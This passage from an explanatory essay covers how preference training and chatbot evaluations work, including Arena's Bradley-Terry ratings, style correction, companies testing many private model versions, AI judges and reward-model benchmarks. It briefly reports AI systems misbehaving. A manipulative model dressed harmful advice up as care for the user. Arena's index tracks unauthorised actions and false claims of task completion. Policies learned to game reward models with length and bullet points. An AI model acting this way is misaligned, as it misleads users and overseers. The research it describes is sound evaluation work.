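The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy so far. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A model of why the woman cares about her brother would also have to come from something she said or did, and its errors could be harder to notice than a wrong prediction about which answer she will click.

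### In defence of what people choose

Preferences have advantages as a standard. People know things about their own lives that developers don't. The woman may have good reasons for keeping her brother away, and may not want to explain them to a chatbot. Approval is also informative in ordinary use. OpenAI still describes the clicks as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

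The main moral argument for following people's stated wishes is respect. Adults are entitled to make their own choices, including poor ones, and a model that overrides those wishes to serve their "true" interests treats them like children. Sharma, McCain and colleagues share this concern, even though they document how approval can reward harm. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help them. They don't regard all deference to AI as a problem, because people sometimes hand over decisions knowingly and willingly.

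Concern for users' welfare can also be a pretext. When Williams and colleagues had a manipulative model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice in terms of the user's well-being. This text may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies, but it shows how easily manipulation can be presented as concern for the user, and companies could present it that way too.

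Someone would still have to set the standards. At present developers largely do this, and they have a commercial interest in what the standards are. Negotiation among everyone affected would be fairer, but it brings back the difficulties of combining conflicting views. Tan and colleagues' best reply is that people can agree on rules for a role without agreeing about what makes a life go well, much as drivers with different destinations can agree on a speed limit.

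These arguments are stronger objections to overriding people's choices than to informing them. If the chatbot says that the brother may feel rejected, the woman can still decide not to call him. Hiding that possibility because she would rather not hear it leaves her with less control over the decision. The defence of preferences therefore does little to justify flattery, since respecting someone's judgement includes giving them the information they need to use it.

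It seems best to treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and to give them more weight where that evidence is better. For the tone of a birthday message, the user's immediate reaction is nearly the only standard. It should count for less when the answer depends on facts the user doesn't know, when the effects come later or fall on someone else, or when the model may have helped create the preference. Users could also choose in advance how blunt they want an assistant to be, and OpenAI has promised a choice of personalities. That choice is still a preference, but people can make it when they aren't upset about a quarrel and hoping the assistant will take their side.

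## How can a claim of improvement be tested?

Developers and researchers use five main kinds of test, and each supports a different claim.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward on new prompts | Training raised the score it was meant to raise, and the rise carries over to new prompts | Whether anyone would like the answers |
| Win rate from human votes | These voters prefer the new answers on these prompts | Faults that voters can't see |
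| Win rate from an AI judge | This judge prefers the new answers | Whether people would agree |
| Benchmark with known answers | The model gets more of these questions right | Tone, usefulness and other kinds of question |
| Study of what users achieve | People do this task better with the new model | Other tasks, and effects that appear later |

For most purposes, the last test comes closest to the intended standard. But it is slow and expensive, so most public claims are based on votes, AI judges and benchmarks.

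### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

A plain average of each model's wins would flatter models that had met weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, with whole models in place of single answers, and chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. On the usual scale,

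P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

A lead of 10 points means a 51% win rate, 100 points means 64%, 200 means 76% and 400 means 91%. Only the differences between scores matter, as with a reward model.

A 100-point lead means that the stronger model wins about 64% of votes, not that it is 64% better. Suppose two models give equally good answers to half of all prompts, and voters split evenly on those. If the stronger model wins 78% of votes on the other half, it wins 64% overall. On harder prompts, where the quality of their answers differs more often, the same two models might be 200 points apart. Like reward scores, the gap also doesn't measure how much the choice between two answers mattered.

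The rating gaps between leading models are small. In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text ratings, the three leading models scored 1506, 1505 and 1500, so the first should beat the third about 51% of the time. Even a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model rated 1280 should win about one vote in five against the leader.

Such gaps are often within the margin of error, so Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest. If two models' ranges overlap, Arena counts them as tied.

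More votes narrow these ranges, but they don't fix the method's other weaknesses. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena combines votes the way a reward model does. The top-rated model can therefore be less useful to people on average than one rated below it, and the ranking can depend on which models are compared most often. Arena reweights the votes to offset its choice of pairings, which addresses only the second problem. A single rating per model also can't represent circular preferences.

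### Correcting for style

Arena's voters, like other raters, tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. In 2024, Arena introduced ratings that correct for this. The formula for these ratings includes an added term that measures the difference in style between the two answers, and Arena uses the votes to estimate how much weight that term should get.

Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time but writes longer answers, and a length advantage of that size wins 57% of votes between otherwise equal models. On the Elo scale, A leads by 100 points, and length accounts for 49 of them. Correcting for length leaves a lead of 51 points, which is a 57% win rate.

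When Arena controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and the Llama model rose to third. In 2025, Arena began controlling for emoji and emotional tone as well.

However, the correction may remove an advantage that a model deserves for helpful style, such as numbering the steps in a recipe. The effect of style also varies by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company found that style had different effects in search answers, and went back to uncorrected ratings for search while it studied them.

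### Entering the best of many versions

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to people, but released a different version to the public. Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the Arena's operators that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the customised model's head-to-head comparisons, arranged to rate the released version as well, and updated their rules. The original votes were genuine, but they were evidence about a model that the public hadn't received.

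Meta had also tested many other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private ones on the arena in the run-up to the release. They argue that a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one gets an inflated rating. (Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models.)

Some of the inflation comes from luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out in reply, this difference is unremarkable, because each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But with margins of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

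Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much testing several versions of a model raises its score. In one passage, they report that testing ten versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as people vote on the released model.

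Arena seems right about luck, but fresh votes don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, although luck may explain part of that gap too. A company that releases the higher-rated version is in effect using best-of-n on whole models, with voters supplying the reward. Arena approves of this because it helps companies find their best models, which is true to the extent that voters can tell which model is best. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response didn't address the practice of picking the best version.

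### The arena in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it. Companies may still test several anonymous versions. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until there are enough new ones. A company that offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the version on the site and the released version are identical.

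Arena keeps finding new biases in the votes. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added one term per bias to the formula before it began counting these votes in May.

Arena also uses evidence other than votes to evaluate agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether a user objects, asks for another attempt or downloads the finished file. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

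Such measures are closer to what people achieve, but they are easy to define badly. Until the end of September, Arena's score for "steerability" counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit and one that made many had more chances to pass. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

### AI judges

AI judges can compare thousands of answers in an hour, so researchers often use them instead of human voters. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models as judges and found that they agreed with Arena's voters on 60 to 70% of pairs. That rate is better than it sounds, because human raters often disagree with one another too.

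How an AI judge disagrees with people matters more than how often. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with 70% of their verdicts. If it reverses the other 30% at random, A still wins 54% of comparisons, and with enough comparisons the judge will rank the models correctly. If all the reversals favour B, A wins only 30%.

Averaging over many comparisons can make an imperfect judge useful. Since July 2026, Arena has given some new models a provisional rating within hours, using a reward model trained on its voters' choices. The company says this reward model predicts votes 8 to 10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do. For models released after the end of its training data, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. The reward model picked the better of two models more than 90% of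 the time when the true gap between them was over 10 points.

The correlation is strong evidence that the reward model can stand in for Arena's voters, but the model also has their blind spots. The correlation may fall if developers train their models to score well on the reward model. Arena suggests using these ratings to shortlist the best models from a large pool, which is already a mild form of optimisation.

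The same circularity arises whenever training and testing use similar judgements. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 Arena-style prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena fairly objects that this shows nothing about human votes, since no human judged the answers. The result is still a reason for caution about reporting an ArenaHard score as a sign of general quality.

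A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of a close relative, because the same training shaped both its writing and its judgments. Consistent with this, Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores vary with how closely an answer resembles particular models' writing. The *R-Align* experiments are open to a similar bias, because Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write reference explanations of why one answer was better than another and to decide whether other judges' explanations matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself one of the judges, it had by far the best results, with explanations that failed to match the reference in only 2 to 6% of its correct choices. It may explain its choices better than the other judges do, or it may have favoured explanations that resembled its own.

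One way to check whether an AI judge favors its own model's answers is to compare how often it picks them with how often informed people do, with authorship hidden from both. Using judges from several companies also helps, unless they learned their preferences from the same data.

### Can a test of the reward model replace a test of the policy?

Training a policy just to test a reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often test the reward model alone. They give it pairs of answers and count how often it scores the better one higher. This *ranking accuracy* is a poor predictor of how good a policy trained with the reward model will be.

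Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how people rate the models trained with them. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and collected human votes on the trained models in Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the standard test at the time, went with a lower rating for the trained model. The experiment used only nine reward models, so the exact correlation is uncertain.

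Lai and colleagues report a starker case from 2026. Two AI judges had almost the same accuracy on three tests, scoring 74.1 and 74.7 on the first, 87.9 and 88.5 on the second, and 65.2 and 65.1 on the third. The team used each judge to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving on general tasks, science, code and instruction following while the other collapsed.

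Their explanation is that the second judge, which led to the collapse, often made the right choice for a bad reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better reply is the sympathetic one, but a judge can pick it because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such choices learns to write bullet points. On one test, the second judge gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge. Training judges to give sound reasons as well as choose correctly led to better policies, although these results also depend on which reasons Gemini 3 Pro rated as sound.

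Accuracy can also mislead because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose two reward models each misrank 10% of pairs. The first misranks answers of nearly the same quality, which does little harm. The second gives its highest scores to polished wrong answers, so strong optimisation will teach the trained model to produce them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting mistakes by how much they would harm training. These weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the link was sometimes still weak.

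Frick and colleagues suggest another test, which more closely resembles training. They collected 32 answers to each question from the same model, with each answer known to be right or wrong, and selected the one the reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups. If the selected answers become less accurate as the groups grow, the reward model is overrating some wrong answers. Many reward models showed this pattern on programming problems.

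Other results are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, reports that its scores are much more closely linked to the trained policy's quality than other tests' scores are. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) finds that RewardBench scores roughly indicate how good a reward model is overall, but that training with a higher-scoring reward model doesn't reliably produce a better policy on ArenaHard. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer. Training with a 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable and led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics contest.

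These tests take little compute and are useful for rejecting bad reward models. Choosing between good ones still requires training a policy with each and testing the results.

### Different measures, different winners

In July 2026, Arena measured how closely its voters' preferences match factual accuracy. AI search agents checked more than 2 million claims from real conversations and estimated the chance that each was true. In each battle, the answer whose claims had the higher average chance of being true won on factuality. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text answers were true.

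Models that voters liked were only slightly more likely to be accurate, and Arena calls voter preference and factuality "largely orthogonal". Most of the top-rated models lost points as factuality got more weight. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models held steady or gained, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Ratings from votes have risen over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models have also steadily improved in factuality.

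Arena's factuality measure has gaps too. It averages over the claims an answer makes, so it doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out a vital warning. If only one of the two answers makes checkable claims and they are true, Arena records a tie. Visitors can choose a ranking that combines votes with factuality, which gets a quarter of the weight by default.

Benchmarks with known answers can also give conflicting results. Some count only right answers, while others also deduct points for wrong guesses, and this choice can change which model scores highest.

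Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest. The first is wrong on 24% of all questions and the second on 3%. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, the second model wins by 37 to 36 per hundred questions. If the questions are about drugs and each wrong answer loses five points, it wins by 25 to −60.

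None of Arena's figures isolates the effect of preference training. Preference training can make a model overconfident, but companies also train these models on demonstrations and on rewards for answers that can be checked, and they start from different pretrained models. Any of these factors could explain why one model makes more false claims than another.

### A test that would isolate preference training

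To measure the effect of preference training, researchers have to train the models themselves, from the same starting point. Frick and colleagues' experiment, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, is a good example. They changed only the reward model and collected 12,190 human votes on the results.

A test of preference training itself would need two more copies of the starting model. One would get no further training. The other would train on the same pairs of answers for as long as the preference-trained model, but with the winners picked at random. If the copy trained on random winners improved as much as the one trained on real preferences, the preferences would not explain the improvement. The team would also need to repeat each run with different random seeds, since reward models with nearly identical accuracy can give higher scores to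 different answers.

Researchers should choose the standard before they see any results, and keep it out of the training. For questions about medicines, pharmacists could write what a safe answer must include. The judges should not include anyone who supplied training labels or any AI related to the reward model. They need sources and enough time to check them, and they should not know which model wrote which answer.

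A test should compare several optimisation strengths, because a single run may stop well before the peak or long after it. It should also vary the amount of preference data, because too little data and too much optimisation can both produce a disappointing policy. Aouad and colleagues varied both with a gold reward, using 600 answers to each of 1,000 real prompts. The same design with informed human judges would cost far more but would test the intended standard more directly.

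Researchers need about 4,900 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%, a gap of 14 points on the arena's scale. They should pick the best optimisation strength using one set of votes and report its result on another, because the best result from several trials is usually partly due to luck.

The last step is to measure what people do with the answers. Each volunteer could use one of the models, without knowing which, to advise an invented patient who takes warfarin and has a sore back. Researchers would record whether the volunteers recommended ibuprofen, and ask them again a month later, without the chatbot, to see whether they remembered the risk of bleeding.
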